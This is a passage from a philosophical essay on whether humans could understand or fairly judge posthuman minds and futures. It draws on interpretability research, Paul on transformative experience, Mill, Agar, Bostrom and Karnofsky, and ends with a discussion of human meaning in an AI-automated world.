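Language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of mostly human writing, so a match between their concepts and ours doesn't show that other minds would arrive at those concepts independently. It is hard, for example, to predict what a frightened character will do without some representation of fear. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors behaved much the same before and after the model was trained to be an assistant, which suggests that most of what they found came from the human writing it learned from. Mazeika and colleagues likewise suspect that larger models' values grow more alike because the models learn from overlapping data.

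The methods also favour human concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 English words, so they could hardly have found an emotion that English has no word for. Mazeika and colleagues wrote their 500 outcomes in language people understand. Schut and colleagues, by contrast, searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players didn't have.

We can therefore learn very little from language models about minds that formed without us. We can learn more about posthumans who descend from humans or learn from human writing, because they would inherit our concepts in a similar way, at least at first. Language models also show that a system can use human ideas of danger and happiness competently without a human body. They are evidence that a non-human system can follow our stories, but this doesn't address the science fiction writers' worry about whether we could follow the stories of such a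 system.

### Agents that have never read a word

A better test would use artificial agents that had never encountered human language. Researchers could put them in a simulated world where they had to find food and build shelters, which they could lose in unrelated ways, through floods, theft or slow decay. The researchers could look for the internal patterns that guided the agents' choices, and only then ask whether any resembled a concept of danger. A good candidate would become active before all three kinds of loss, but not before harmless events that looked similar. Strengthening it should make the agents protect what they had, and weakening it should make them careless, as S.M. was with the snakes.

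Dubey and colleagues' agents learned without language, but their designers had built expectations and aspirations into their rewards, so finding either in the agents would prove little. Similarly, researchers who put floods and thieves in a simulated world have decided in advance that it will contain dangers. They could reduce this problem by varying the world, for instance by restoring some agents from copies whenever a flood destroyed them. If those agents stopped reacting to their own destruction but still reacted to threats to their shelters, they would have something like an upload's altered sense of danger.

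The most interesting result would be a pattern that strongly guided the agents' choices but nobody could name. Researchers could show people many examples of it, as Schut and colleagues did with the grandmasters, and test whether those people learned to predict when it would appear. If nobody could learn to, the pattern might be an evaluative concept that humans can't share, or it might just be too complicated, like the chess position that the child could not follow.

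## How can we judge a future we may not recognise?

People may have to decide whether they want posthuman goods long before anyone can imagine them. A parliament might vote on whether to allow brain implants that produce new emotions, and a patient might have to accept or refuse one. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that someone who thought the future completely unknowable would have no reason to steer towards a good one. By the same logic, they would have no reason to resist the future either. But people already make some choices whose results they can't imagine.

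### Paul on choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to suppose that they could become vampires. Their friends have already done it and love it, but say no human can understand what it is like. The friends' enthusiasm is hard to interpret because, as vampires, they may like things they would once have found revolting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such experiences teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and change her core preferences or goals. Tasting a new fruit can do the first. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of durian. You can't learn from other people's descriptions what it tastes like or how much you would value tasting it. Becoming a parent may change someone in both ways.

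Both changes make it hard to choose as an expected utility maximiser would, by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. If you can't imagine an outcome, you need another way to find its value. And if an outcome would change what you care about, you have to decide whether to judge it by your present values or your later ones. Suppose a woman is considering a redesign of her mind, and we somehow knew how she would score each possible life before and after the redesign.

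| Who is judging | Staying human | Becoming posthuman |
|---|---|---|
| The woman now | 60 | 20 |
| The posthuman she would become | 10 | 90 |

She has good reason to refuse, but if she accepted she would be delighted. Averaging the two judges' scores gives 35 for staying human and 55 for becoming posthuman, but a point may not mean the same to both judges. If engineers built minds that felt everything ten times as strongly, averaging would nearly always favour the redesign.

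Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This is a sensible way to decide whether to try durian, because a bad experience ends quickly, but it is riskier when the change can't be undone.

Other philosophers think Paul underestimates what people can work out beforehand. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that a new experience usually resembles some familiar ones, which is often enough to estimate how desirable it would be. Someone who has eaten strong cheese might give herself a 60 per cent chance of enjoying durian, worth 10 to her, and a 40 per cent chance of hating it, worth −5. The expected value is 6 − 2 = 4, so she should try it. *Experience Transformation and Imagination* argues that Paul's strict definition makes her overlook a more interesting question: how people could learn to imagine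 themselves in new situations. Novels may teach this. A reader who has followed a character through the first year of parenthood still doesn't know what it is like, but it will probably surprise her less.

Posthuman experiences would resemble ours less and less as posthumans changed. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, thinks we may have no alternative to choosing by our current desires and values. He adds that these already include some openness to change, which is how people cope with ordinary transformative choices. A student who leaves home, for example, expects to come back with different opinions and may want to. Blackford doubts that this openness extends as far as radical enhancement and sees some reason to go in small steps.

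### Mill's judges

Mill wanted people to judge between two pleasures only if they had experienced both, because those who know only one can easily be wrong. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that if a pig or a fool disagrees with Socrates about how to live, it is because they know only their own side of the question.

A redesigned posthuman could remember both human and posthuman life and still be an unreliable judge of which is better. The philosopher Nicholas Agar illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), according to a review of his 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Aliens take over sleeping people, who keep all their memories but acquire the aliens' values. They can no longer love anyone or be ambitious, and they think life is much better without the disappointments. They then try to convert everyone else. If we simply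 counted the preferences of those who remember both lives, the alien life would easily win.

Mill noticed a milder version of this problem. Some people who had enjoyed poetry in their youth later gave it up for idle pleasures, and he thought they had lost the ability to enjoy poetry, not that they had found the idle pleasures better. If we apply the same rule to posthumans, a competent judge must still be able to enjoy both lives, not just remember the old one. The converted humans in the film fail this test because they can't love. A posthuman who could still fall in love and enjoy a folk song, but preferred her new pleasures, would be a much better judge.

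Another way to judge such a future would be to send someone there and ask for their verdict when they return. Bostrom (2008) opens *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* with a remark by the philosopher George Berkeley, who was inclined to think that anyone who had been an angel for an hour would loathe returning even to the world's brightest throne. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines a waiting room whose doors lead to different utopias. Before going through one, each person chooses a rule for reconsidering, such as being brought back to the waiting room after ten years.

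It matters which mind returns to the waiting room. If the traveller keeps her new values, we face the same problem as with the body snatchers. If engineers restore her old brain, she may remember that her hour as an angel was wonderful but not why. We might still learn something if she went back and forth several times and, with her human values restored each time, kept choosing the same door.

Bostrom applies a test like Mill's to changes that people have already gone through. He argues that healthy ninety-year-olds are better judges than twenty-year-olds of whether life at ninety is worth living, and most of them want to go on living. Outsiders often get this wrong. In one study he cites, researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much time they would give up for excellent health. About 41 per cent would give up none, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month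 in twelve. People asked to answer on the patients' behalf expected them to give up considerably more.

Bostrom also acknowledges that a judge's experience can distort her judgement. People close to death might cling to life out of irrational fear. He suspects that gifted musicians are at least as eager as others to become more musical. This would suggest that musical ability is worth having, but they may have become good only because they already cared so much about music.

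### Agar on superhuman chess

Agar accepts what he calls moderate enhancement, which improves people to about the best that humans can now achieve, but rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond it. He doesn't deny that much cleverer people might cure cancer, but his objection concerns what the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre called internal goods. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) explains, a chess player may win prize money, which is external to the game, but the pleasure of planning an attack exists only in playing it.

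Agar thinks we value such goods when we can imagine, more or less accurately, doing the activity ourselves. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014) describes his main example, chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and nobody can imagine thinking like that. An amateur can read Kasparov's notes on a game and see what he was trying to do, partly because Kasparov was once a beginner too. Agar concludes that human chess will always interest human spectators more than computer chess, however badly humans lose. He allows that superhumans might find their own activities thrilling, but thinks this gives us little reason to want those activities now.

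Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this explains what excites us without showing what we ought to value. It also doubts that imagination fails as early as Agar supposes. Agar's examples include a hypothetical blood implant that would let people sprint for fifteen minutes or more, so a marathon might have to be 262 miles long to challenge them. But anyone who can imagine sprinting and imagine running for a long time can presumably combine the two.

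The remark about Kasparov also counts against Agar. A superhuman player who had started as an ordinary human would once have played at her fans' level too, and might be able to explain her games to them. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans came to appreciate some of them, even though AlphaZero had never been a beginner among humans. But they were among the best players in the world, and a club player might have learned much less from the same puzzles.

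The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks what someone in the eighteenth century would have made of computers, which have extended human abilities enormously. An eighteenth-century Agar could have condemned them on the same grounds, and most of us would think he was wrong. The reviewer adds that anti-communists, Roman critics of the early Christians and defenders of racial segregation all believed their opponents had lost their minds to an alien set of values. These examples show that horror at a change is weak evidence against it, though they don't refute Agar, since some people really do lose good values.

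### Bostrom's valley

Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be very good for us, though he accepts that many posthuman lives would be wretched. He counts anyone with a single greatly enhanced capacity as posthuman, so a healthy 200-year-old would qualify even if she thought and felt exactly as we do. His best evidence, about old people who want to live longer, supports the value of a life like hers much better than the value of a life full of emotions that no human has felt.

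Bostrom offers an analogy for the stranger posthuman lives. A tribe has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. One day a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea stretching to the horizon. The villagers haven't explored any of it, but they could reasonably guess that so much land contains something valuable. Bostrom thinks the range of possible posthuman lives is likewise far larger than the range of human ones, and that only a lack of imagination would make us think the best lives were all human ones.

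The analogy shows that our ignorance is no reason to expect nothing of value. But a large country also has more places to get lost, and knowing the size of the range doesn't help us choose a direction. The villagers also know what they are hoping for, and would recognise a river full of fish. If everything beyond the ridge were useful only to people with different bodies, they might ask why the discovery should matter to them.

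Some critics think a human would gain nothing by becoming posthuman, just as a clover would gain nothing by turning into a rhododendron, because what is good for us depends on our way of life. Bostrom replies that people, unlike clovers, can care about what they might become. He grants that humans have reason to sleep, but thinks this gives them no reason to refuse a change that would remove their need for it. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he makes the puzzle harder with a story about a rich man who leaves his fortune for the benefit of an electric room heater. The trustees eventually give the heater a mind. It is difficult to say whether they have benefited the heater or just used its parts to make somebody else.

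Unlike a heater, a person has memories and aims that could survive the change. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest if she changes gradually, chooses each step freely, keeps her memories and many of her relationships, and can still use her old abilities from time to time. Mill's test also requires the last condition, so a person who met it would be more likely to survive and better able to tell us whether the change had been worth it.

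### Why described utopias put people off

People's reactions to an imagined future may depend as much on how it is described as on the future itself. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports surveying several hundred people about various utopias, some from existing books and some he wrote himself. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5, but single features did very well. For example, a world in which no one goes hungry scored at least 4.5.

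He thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull, because they lack conflict; homogeneous, because many different ways of living are hard to describe at once; and alien, because they leave out many small things that people value but couldn't list. An author can avoid homogeneity by promising only that everyone will live as they choose, as the most popular utopia in his survey did. But such a world is hard to picture, so few people find it moving.

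If Karnofsky is right, disgust at a described utopia is weak evidence about how good it would be to live there, and so is attraction. People who like the sound of a future where everyone is free may each be imagining their own current life with more money.

In *Actually possible*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) draws a similar contrast between concrete utopias, which describe a slightly improved version of ordinary life, and sublime ones, which emphasise how far the future would exceed our understanding. He worries that the concrete kind is much too modest, and borrows a joke from Bostrom about apes who consider evolving into humans and list unlimited bananas as the main advantage. The sublime kind can lose all content, like a heaven that consists only of eternal union with God.

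Carlsmith's solution is to start from the best moments people have had and imagine going much further in the same direction. He expects a real utopia to be very strange but still recognisable, because anyone who fully understood it would see in it what had once moved them about love or beauty. This is a hope rather than a finding, and he names a way it could fail. Human values might be too small, so that we don't or can't care about anything so much deeper and more intense. His method would also miss any good that isn't an extension of something people have already experienced.

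### Forty small reductions in grief

Karnofsky says that much of modern life would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but that a person who lived through those 300 years one step at a time might feel all right about it. He thinks this partly explains why radical utopias repel people, and that people are entirely justified in resisting a very different world they haven't reached gradually.

So perhaps we needn't judge the distant future at all. We could judge only the next change and leave later ones to later people. To see what is wrong with this, suppose that people normally grieve for a year after the death of a husband or wife, and that a new treatment can shorten this. Each generation shortens the grief it grew up with by a tenth, and regards the change as a mercy. After n generations, the number of months is

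12 × 0.9ⁿ

Grief lasts about six weeks after twenty generations and about five days after forty. The first generation would be appalled, and might say that anyone who recovered from a husband's death in five days had never loved him. Yet nobody along the way made a choice that their own generation rejected.

This can happen because each generation compares only two neighbouring lives, using the standard it grew up with, so nobody compares a year of grief with five days of it. Changing in small steps doesn't remove Paul's problem either, since *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up gradually over long periods.

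But the same pattern can describe progress. Suppose each generation hits its children a tenth less often than the one before. The first generation, which believed that beating built character, might be just as shocked by the fortieth, and most people today would side with the fortieth. So neither approval at every step nor the first generation's horror shows whether the end is better or worse than the beginning.

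Approval at each step shows that nobody forced the change on the people who had to live with it, and that those who knew life just before and just after it preferred life after. If they can go back, they also have a chance to correct mistakes, which matters over a long series of changes. If each of forty decisions has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. A few mistakes needn't outweigh dozens of improvements, but a society that had lost the ability to grieve for longer than it does couldn't easily find out whether losing that ability was a mistake.

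We can try to tell progress from drift by asking what reasons the later generation could give the earlier one. The Canadian Philosophical Association's *Species Identity* suggests we should make room for successors if "their values are developments of our values". Parents who stopped hitting their children could tell the first generation that beaten children are frightened and turn out no better. The first generation cared how its children turned out, so it might have been persuaded. If the people who grieve for five days can say only that grief is unpleasant, they are telling the first generation something it already knew and had weighed against what grief expressed.

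It would also help to have some people who had refused the treatment, and to preserve the old elegies. Readers who could still be moved by the elegies would have some idea of what they had given up. If the elegies only puzzled the fortieth generation, it should be less confident that it had compared the two lives properly.

Someone who grew up before a change needs to live with it for a while before anyone decides on the next one. If a Singularity packed forty such changes into a few years, people might still approve each one, but hardly anyone would have had time to notice the effects of the last few.

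### Families, games and being of use

In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the Singularity as happening bit by bit, with each wonder soon becoming routine. He expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families, being creative, playing games and swimming in lakes, but he thought the decade would be unlike any before it in other important ways. He wrote that a farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs, and he hoped that we would think the same of jobs a thousand years from now.

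Altman runs a company that wants people to welcome its products, so he has a motive to sound reassuring. His list also concerns the next decade or so, when most people will presumably still have human brains, so it gives us no evidence about posthumans. His example of the farmer is more useful. She would misjudge our jobs if she thought we found them pointless, but she might be right that we no longer do anything as plainly necessary as growing food.

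Some people fear that nobody will need them in a world where AI systems do everything better, even if they don't expect to go hungry. They also fear that learning something difficult will feel hollow when a machine could have told them the answer. Others reply that they have always enjoyed playing chess against people who could easily beat them. That is a fair point about chess, which was never useful, but it is less comforting to a doctor who took up medicine because her patients would otherwise have died.

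Most of *Deep Utopia* is about this fear. Bostrom argues that very advanced technology would make more than jobs unnecessary, which he calls deep redundancy. Someone who jogs to keep fit could take a pill instead, and a parent might learn that a robot would bring up her child better. Some of his answers are familiar. People could still feel great pleasure and do things for their own sake. They could also take on goals that require effort, as a climber does when she skips the cable car.

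His most interesting answer is that other people's wishes can make someone irreplaceable. If a man wants his sister to sing at his wedding, a machine with a better voice can't take her place. The doctor might not think this made up for the patients she used to save, but the singer would understand what the doctor meant by being needed.
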